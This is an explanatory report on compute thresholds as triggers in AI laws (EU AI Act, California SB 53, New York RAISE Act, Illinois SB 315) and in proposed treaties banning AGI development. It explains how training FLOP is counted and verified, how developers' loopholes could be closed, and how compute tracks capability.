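# Compute metrics as triggers for enforcing a ban on AGI development

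## What is a compute trigger, and which ones exist in law or have been proposed?

A compute trigger is an amount of computing power that sets off a defined response from whoever enforces a rule, such as registration, inspection or, in the extreme case, a shutdown. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written such triggers into laws on advanced AI. Campaigners and researchers who want to stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, have proposed triggers with much heavier consequences. Some of their proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

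The obvious measure is the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. A monitor could instead count chips, add up the speed of all the chips in one building, or measure how fast those chips exchange data. Each measure catches some projects and misses others.

### How developers make a model, and what there is to count

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The developer starts with arbitrary weights and has the model predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and code. After each batch, a training program adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the predictions a little better. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but is awkward to use.

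The developer then trains the same model further, which is called post-training. This uses chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behavior that scores well. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

Training an AI model consists almost entirely of adding and multiplying decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For recent models, this number is so large that people write it as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

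The speed of a chip or group of chips is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP/s relates to FLOP as kilometers per hour relates to kilometers. A common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates one H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a single chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Developers therefore connect chips into clusters, sets of chips that can work on one job. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need under twelve days at peak speed. No real job keeps every chip fully busy, and at 40% utilization, meaning 40% of peak speed, the work would take about a month.

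A limit on total compute applies to a project, while a limit on computing speed applies to a facility. A slow facility can still reach a large total if it runs for long enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in around a week. A facility's speed can be measured as soon as it is switched on, but the total for a run is only a planned figure until the run ends. A speed limit also applies whatever the chips are used for, including inference, which a count of training compute leaves out.

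### Why a ban needs a number

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a machine in a data center, so the treaty also sets numerical limits. If a developer exceeds them without authorization, the parties presume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the real purpose.

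The drafters say they would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settle on compute as "an available proxy". Evaluators can test a model only once it exists, and by then anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run it. Scher and colleagues point out that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take far more invasive measures.

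Regulators could test a model before its training ends, because developers save intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. Under the draft treaty, a technical body can demand checkpoints from mid-sized training runs and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. But regulators still have to choose which training runs to evaluate, and the treaty uses a compute threshold for that too. Capability tests can therefore supplement a compute trigger, but they are a poor replacement for one when the aim is to prevent the model from being built.

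Arms control offers precedents for this kind of proxy. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement. Scher and colleagues cite both and argue that such caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative terms. The comparison is fair but limited, because a kiloton measures explosive energy, which is very nearly what the negotiators cared about, while an arithmetic operation is only an input to what worries AI treaty drafters.

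Software that reads chip counters, power meters and network equipment could do much of the checking, but it needs a trigger that it can compute from what it observes. For example, multiplying the number of chips in a building by the rated speed of each and the hours they ran gives an upper limit on the FLOP that the building can have performed. No similar calculation can show whether a model is "dangerous" or "state of the art", or how good the developer's algorithms are. If the trigger depends on a judgment, or on a fact that only the developer knows, the system has to wait for a human expert or trust the developer's declaration.

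### Four tests for a trigger

Four questions serve to compare the candidate metrics.

- Can someone other than the developer observe the value, without relying on the developer's word?
- How hard is it to stay under the line while still doing what the ban forbids?
- How closely does the value follow dangerous capability, so that models over the line are the worrying ones and models under it are not?
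- Is the value available early enough for someone to act on it, ideally before training begins?

A metric that does well on one of these often does badly on another. Chips in a warehouse are easy to count before anyone trains anything, but the count is weak evidence of what their owner will build. A thorough capability test measures nearly the right thing, but it comes too late.

California's SB 53 (2025, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents) contains criteria close to part of this list. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to favor definitions that are simple to apply, that let a developer find out before training whether the law covers it, and that parties other than the developer can verify. The law does not list resistance to evasion. That omission is defensible in a disclosure law, since a developer who stays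 below the threshold avoids only some reporting duties, but drafters of a ban would have to include this criterion.

### Triggers in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the pattern for compute triggers in the United States. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, the order contained two complementary definitions of a "dual-use foundation model", one based on dangerous abilities and one on a threshold of 10^26 operations in training. The threshold determined who had to report to the government. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, about a hundred thousand H100s, if the links between its machines ran faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the later laws in the table below has a comparable trigger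 for clusters.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties.

American states went back to the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The law also counts anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute as a developer. But the main disclosure duty applies at release, when the model already exists.

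New York now uses the same definition as California. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost threshold of more than $100 million in training compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no cost threshold and repeats California's wording on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which uses the same compute threshold and adds the first requirement for outside audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations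 on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

| Measure | Trigger | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations in training; or a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s with links above 100 Gbit/s | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in training | Presumption of systemic risk, extra duties | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, later training included | Transparency report at release, incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
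| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, later training included | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 |

Lawmakers deliberately set the American threshold high. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded it, and cited a projection that about 30 would by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection is roughly right, a fixed threshold that now covers only the few leading models will cover a large number of models within a few years.

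Congress has not enacted a compute trigger, but its drafters have mostly chosen the same threshold. A 2025 bill covered systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold in the July 2026 text from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised that bill, and two rivals appeared in the autumn: Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three by the powers they would give the government but gives no compute threshold for any of them, so the July figure is the best available guide to where a federal threshold would fall.

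The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the center could use this power to cap it. No American law has yet set a compute cap.

The Trump administration's 2026 executive order on frontier models, which sets up a voluntary regime, contains no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered, according to Crowell & Moring. As of October 2026 the administration had not published the resulting framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the things still unclear. A secret trigger may suit a security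 agency, but developers who have not seen it cannot tell in advance whether it applies to them, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly.

### Limits in the proposed bans

The most useful comparison of the proposed bans is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the Existential Risk Observatory, which examines how a monitor could enforce each of eight proposed international agreements on AI. It defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Under this definition, an agreement has to control all hardware above the threshold.

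Four of the eight proposals give numerical limits. Besides the treaty by Scher and colleagues, they are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish strict limits, above which the activity is forbidden, from regulated limits, above which it needs a license (Miotti, Aguirre) or monitoring (Scher).

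| Proposal | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Forbidden above (FLOP/s) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | none | 10^22 | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^18 |

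The speed limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues is equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's to roughly 100,000. Combining a speed limit with a cap on total compute gives inspectors time to notice a developer who obeys the speed limit but plans to exceed the cap, which neither limit does alone. Under the *Narrow Path* limits, a facility running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to accumulate 10^27 FLOP.

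The strictest proposed cap on training is a thousand times lower than the loosest. A hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, so it would trigger no duties there, but it would trigger extra duties in the EU. Miotti and Aguirre would each require a license for it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid it, as would Scher and colleagues, whose cap is fifty times lower. The people behind these proposals broadly agree about the danger, but their limits differ because so little is known about where it begins. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they give this as a reason to set the cap low.

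The draft treaty's separate limit for post-training covers further training of models that already exist, which the other figures do not address. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had released the weights for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can prohibit people from training them much further. The draft therefore treats any new training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues also regulate later modifications, but their license requirement depends on whether a change increases the model's capabilities and has no FLOP figure. Capability is closer to the real concern than compute is, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

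The remaining four proposals, by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, study verification methods and leave the threshold to negotiators. But negotiators cannot design inspections without knowing the threshold, because some methods work less well at lower levels. Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking new chips and monitoring known facilities remain workable as the threshold falls, while finding hidden facilities becomes intractable.

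### Scrutiny and prohibition

Enacted laws use compute to decide whom to scrutinize, while proposed bans use it to decide what to forbid. Both use thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but a mistake would have very different consequences under a ban than under the existing laws, which is a reason not to treat those laws as a first draft of a ban.

Under a law like California's SB 53, a compute threshold that catches a harmless model makes a company write an unnecessary report, while one that misses a dangerous model leaves the state with less information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. According to SB 53's preamble, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further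 legislation. Legislators can accept that gap because they expect to close it later. The penalties are also limited. New York's RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Under a ban, a threshold that catches a harmless model destroys all of the model's value, which is why Scher and colleagues allow their technical body to make exceptions for such things as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, it permits what the ban exists to prevent, and if the drafters are right about the stakes, it will be too late to amend the treaty. Developers also have more to gain from evading a ban. A company that stays just under 10^26 FLOP in California avoids some compliance work, whereas one that stays just under a prohibition's threshold while still making progress toward AGI gains what its competitors have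 given up. So a metric that few developers bother to evade under a disclosure law could attract determined evasion under a ban, and regulators would get little warning from its record under the disclosure law.

Some rules fall between scrutiny and prohibition. Below its prohibition threshold, the draft treaty applies far heavier scrutiny than any of the state laws to training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The developer must hand over all training code, give supervised access to all training data and estimate the total FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before training starts. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues report, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Such a licensing rule combines scrutiny with the power to refuse, although it applies to release and a ban would apply to training.

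The thresholds for the two kinds of trigger also tend to move in opposite directions over time. A disclosure law aimed at the leading companies has to raise its threshold as computing gets cheaper, or it will end up covering everyone. Under the July FRONTIER Act, according to its section-by-section summary, a Commerce official could raise the compute threshold by rule. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a ban's threshold has to fall to keep covering that capability, as Koopmanschap and Barten conclude.

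A compute threshold may have to be lowered quickly. California's Department of Technology makes recommendations once a year, and the 2025 bill in Congress would have required a joint resolution before any new definition could take effect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agrees to keep it, and either country can veto it.

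## How is training compute counted, and can an outsider check the count?

Developers calculate the number of operations in a training run, rather than counting them one by one, from either the model's design or the chips that trained it. They can do this beforehand from a plan or afterwards from records. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains and compares both methods. The two usually agree to within a factor of two. Choices about which operations to include can change the total by much more, and outsiders who have to guess the inputs can also make much larger errors.

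### Counting from the model

The short formula is

training compute = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a piece of one.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the training program performs per weight for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The program then works backward through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about four operations per weight, twice as many as the prediction, because at every layer the program has to calculate how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. It uses the result for the inputs to continue the calculation in the previous layer.

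Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer. Erben and colleagues cite a detailed calculation for Llama that includes attention and gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the formula's result is about 6% too low. Only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. The gap would be wider for a model trained mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, and a regulator would need the detailed calculation.

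Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The idle weights take part in no arithmetic for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

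6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times the correct figure. This would place the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 when it is well below.

### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilization

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which have a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Language-model training typically runs at 20% to 60% of peak speed. At 40%, this cluster would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

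Suppose a monitor knows only that a training run used 16,384 H100s for 68 days. The total would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilization, 5.7 × 10^25 at 60%, and 9.5 × 10^25 at 100%. The monitor can therefore be fairly sure that the run passed 10^25 and certain that it stayed below 10^26, without learning anything about the model or its data.

That certainty depends on the number format. Chips can use numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the speed. The peak speed used above is for 16-bit numbers. If the developer used 8-bit numbers throughout, the ceiling would rise to 1.9 × 10^26 and the monitor could no longer rule out a run above 10^26. When a cluster mixes formats, Erben and colleagues advise regulators to assume the smallest format, which makes an overestimate more likely than an underestimate.

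They generally prefer this method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and lets developers keep their designs private. But it cannot tell one use of the chips from another, so if the law exempts some kinds of computation, only the model-based formula can exclude them.

For 23 models with enough published detail to apply both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both results and let the regulator use their geometric mean (their annex says harmonic mean, but the two means are nearly equal for a gap of that size). Such discrepancies matter more under a ban, because a developer planning a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP under the 10^24 cap proposed by Scher and colleagues could honestly calculate a total below the cap with one formula and above it with the other. A ban would need to specify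 the formula or set the cap with a margin for error.

Both formulas work on planned values, so developers can supply the required figure before training begins. Erben and colleagues think developers can give a high-confidence estimate between a few days and two weeks before the main run, when they have fixed the design and committed the chips. Three months or more before training, the figure is still very uncertain. A developer who keeps updating one model indefinitely never reaches a clear starting point, so a rule would have to cover the compute planned over some fixed period.

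### What belongs in the total

Both formulas leave open which computation to include. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would include only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, that later training is small by comparison (usually around 1%, and 14% in the largest normal case they knew of), and that developers fine-tune the same model too often for recounting to be practical.

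The second argument has weakened. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, according to Erben and colleagues, who say they would not have expected this a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and warns that it could soon make up most of the total. California, New York and the EU all include later training in their counts, and a ban that left it out would cover a shrinking share of training compute.

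Erben and colleagues start by presuming that everything counts, then apply two tests. A computation counts if it directly updates the weights of the final model or if it creates training material that depends on that model's current state.

| Computation | Does it count under their proposal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Changes the final weights |
| The model's own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning | Yes | The attempts depend on the model's current state |
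| A teacher model's outputs, when a new model learns to imitate them directly | Yes, but not the training of the teacher | The outputs serve this particular training run |
| Writing reusable synthetic data with another model | No, only the training on it | The data could serve any model |
| Failed runs and abandoned branches | No | They add to general knowledge, not to these weights |
| Averaging separately trained models into one | Any shared base once, plus each model's own further training | All of it shaped the final weights |
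| Building a mixture of experts out of finished models | Only the largest of them | Combining them adds little new ability |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Yes, each operation counts as one | Precision has little effect on the result |

In reinforcement learning, the count can depend heavily on which operations are included. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the operations that adjusted the weights would leave out more than 99% of the total. The table's second row includes the search. Language models' attempts at tasks, known as rollouts, now raise the same question of what to count.

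The JRC proposal's treatment of distillation is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), which passes on abilities that took a great deal of compute to create. The proposal counts the compute used to run the teacher toward the student's total, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat distillation as one of several ways of reusing earlier work that lower a model's recorded compute without lowering its abilities, along with fine-tuning, enlarging an already trained model, and using more inference. But counting the teacher's training would also give absurd results, because every small model that learned from a very large one would be assigned the large model's whole total. Erben and colleagues also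 point out that nobody has a reliable way to determine how much of a teacher's compute ended up in the student. A ban could avoid this problem by restricting distillation from any model above the cap, whatever the student's own total.

It is also difficult to decide how to count later modifications to a model. California adds the compute used in the new training to the original total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the resulting model if the additional training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times the draft treaty's fixed cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. The European rule determines who is responsible for the paperwork, so it can ignore modest changes.

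The JRC proposal was written with a disclosure law in mind. It would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for it. It can tolerate omissions because the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even when it falls below the threshold. A ban that relied on a FLOP cap alone would have no such fallback. Leaving out failed runs also makes sense if the purpose is to predict what one model can do, because they leave no trace in the final weights. But developers learn from failed runs how to train the next model better, so there is reason for a ban on progress toward AGI to limit that learning too.

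The study is not quite consistent about low precision. Its rule is to count every operation as one, yet it suggests that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16 for experimental models with one-bit weights. It gets that figure by comparing the energy that the two kinds of arithmetic use (7.66 picojoules against 0.20), not by counting operations. A regulator who adopted it would be reporting energy use as FLOP, and the recorded total would fall almost fortyfold for a model that processes just as many weights and tokens.

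### One model with two totals

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, is where two sensible rules collide most directly. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the EU threshold of 10^25. Now suppose that a larger model with 400 billion active parameters wrote a third of the training text. Writing a token takes only the forward calculation, two operations per parameter, so the cost of producing those 5 trillion tokens was

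2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Under the rule of Erben and colleagues, the compute used to generate the synthetic data does not count, and the total stays at 9 × 10^24. But Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that do count. Including it raises the total to 1.3 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold.

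Developers often have a model write several answers and keep only the best. If the larger model wrote ten tokens for every one kept, and the rule counts them all, the total rises further, to 4.9 × 10^25, even though the finished model would be the same in all three cases.

One argument against counting the compute used to generate training data is that text written by a model should be treated like any other text. An auditor may also be unable to tell which parts of a data set came from a model. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a published data set that drew on 17 models, many of them closed models with unknown compute. Nobody who trains on it could work out the full total. But excluding this compute lets a developer move a growing share of the work outside the count.

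The gap can be even wider when a developer combines finished models. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts, the total under the largest-model rule in the table is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, plus any training after the merger. Adding all ten gives 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American states' threshold of 10^26. Erben and colleagues chose the lower figure for practicality, but they concede that it could hide compute and say regulators may have to reconsider if developers start to exploit it.

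### Estimates from outside

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so most figures for recent models are guesses. Anthropic offered a rare check on some of them in December 2026. Co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point that day, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

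In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models started out with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training, worked out what might have gone wrong. An outsider cannot see the number of parameters, so Nesov had inferred it from the economics of running the model, using an assumed utilization of 60% to 70%. The result was 650 billion active parameters. Nesov then assumed that the developer had used 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion in all:

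6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Nesov now thinks that utilization was perhaps 40%, which implies a smaller model of about 450 billion active parameters, and that there were more like 60 tokens for each parameter:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Each change is plausible, but together they cut the estimate to a quarter and put the model below 10^26 instead of above it. Because the amount of data is a multiple of the model's size, any error in the size enters the formula twice.

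There had been a similar correction earlier. In March 2025, Willison (2025) recorded a note by the writer Ethan Mollick saying that Anthropic had contacted him after an article and told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. In both cases, the public got more accurate information because the developer chose to provide it.

The known errors are all overestimates, but a monitor should not assume that future errors will be too. They all concern Anthropic, which, according to McCandlish, believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The same assumptions could produce an underestimate for a developer that wastes compute. The JRC study also suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but this would flag honest developers with better algorithms along with those that under-reported their compute.

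### Checking a declared figure

Current rules depend on what developers report. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total was correct or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

A regulator can at least test a report for consistency by asking for both calculations and comparing them with the electricity the run consumed. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible under the AI Act's existing powers, but they admit that it will not expose fraud, since the developer supplies all the inputs and can make them agree. They would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, a tolerance as wide as the gap between the European and American thresholds. Employees who know the real figure are another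 source, and EU law already protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the act.

Cloud companies hold better evidence about the developers who rent from them. For billing and maintenance, they record the number and type of chips a customer used, how long they were used and how they were networked. Ansari classes these records as usable today. They give an upper limit on the customer's training compute, much like the 68-day calculation above, and the developer does not control them. They provide little evidence about a developer who owns the data center or belongs to the same corporate group as the cloud company, and no provider can see what a customer does elsewhere. Software can also distinguish training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. It reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when users cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against users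 who disguise their work.

An auditor inside the company can see much more. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined the company's internal data. METR was studying how far AI speeds up research, not auditing FLOP, but the arrangement shows that a developer can open its records to an outsider. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors. This would matter less to a treaty body, which needs to know the figure but doesn't need to publish it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to go further and place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

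Access alone does not make the count reliable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours, purpose and model for every job, and that an independent auditor check the logs. They conclude that the basic version of this scheme would not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could hold the error to around 6%, though nobody has yet run such a system with companies that have that motive. If they are right, the auditors' error would be smaller than the gap between the results of the two standard formulas for counting compute.

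### Measuring at the chip

The most ambitious proposals, which go back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a chinchilla?*, would no longer leave the measurement to the developer. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough information about the training run to show an inspector how those weights were produced. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unrecorded stock. The scheme links the arithmetic to a particular model, which a simple counter cannot do because a chip performs the same multiplications whether it is training a model or running one. Erben and colleagues judge that the scheme could be highly effective, but that the technology for it does not exist yet.

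Ansari describes three designs for a meter on the chip itself. The cheapest would adapt counters that the H100 already has, which track operations and data traffic. Engineers built these counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against an adversary. The second design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which permits only a licensed amount of computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be exposed on its surface. The third design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure between the chip and the outside world. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

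Chip-based metering is still in research and development, and no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained one. If work had begun in April 2026, when the taxonomy appeared, metering would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Enforcers of a ban that started sooner would have to get compute totals from inspectors and company records.

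## How well does training compute track dangerous capability?

A count of training compute, however accurate, is useful for a ban only if regulators can infer from it roughly what the finished model can do. They can infer a good deal about models built in the same period with similar methods. The link between compute and capability weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. It weakens further when much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning or from heavy computation when the model is used.

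### What the scaling laws measured

The case for compute starts with regularities called scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained language models of many sizes and used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each one predicted text it had not seen in training. At each position in the text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 2 bits per token, and at one in eight the loss is 3 bits.

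Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, provided the researchers divided the compute well between a larger model and more data:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Increasing it a hundredfold reduces the loss by 21%. Some of the trends in the study held across more than seven powers of ten. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it.

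Regulators cannot set a limit from this curve alone, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody can deduce from a 21% lower loss that a model has become able to plan a cyberattack or carry out AI research. Researchers have tried to link loss to ability, for instance by estimating how hard it would be to tell a model's writing from a person's at a given loss, or by checking whether loss or compute correlates with benchmark scores. But benchmark scores help only if they reflect real-world ability, and designing benchmarks that do is notoriously hard.

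The curve also assumes that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, so the whole curve shifts when developers improve either. MIRI concludes that scaling laws support the general prediction that models will become more capable as compute grows, but cannot show which abilities will appear at a given amount of training compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in 2024, when President Biden's executive order was still in force and the EU's AI Act was new. They argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and that a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. They also argue that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures do more harm.

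Much of Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds is practical. Regulators can get a compute figure before training, but they can't yet test the model's capabilities or count its users. Training also costs more as compute increases, so a threshold applies to the developers with the most resources and spares small ones. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which reduces the benefit of evasion. That last argument holds only if the developer keeps the same architecture and training algorithm. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, but they describe this as gradual progress in the field rather than active evasion.

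Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as an initial filter. It would give regulators a view of the largest models and push companies to study the risks. What a company then has to do would depend on evaluations of its model. They would also allow precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

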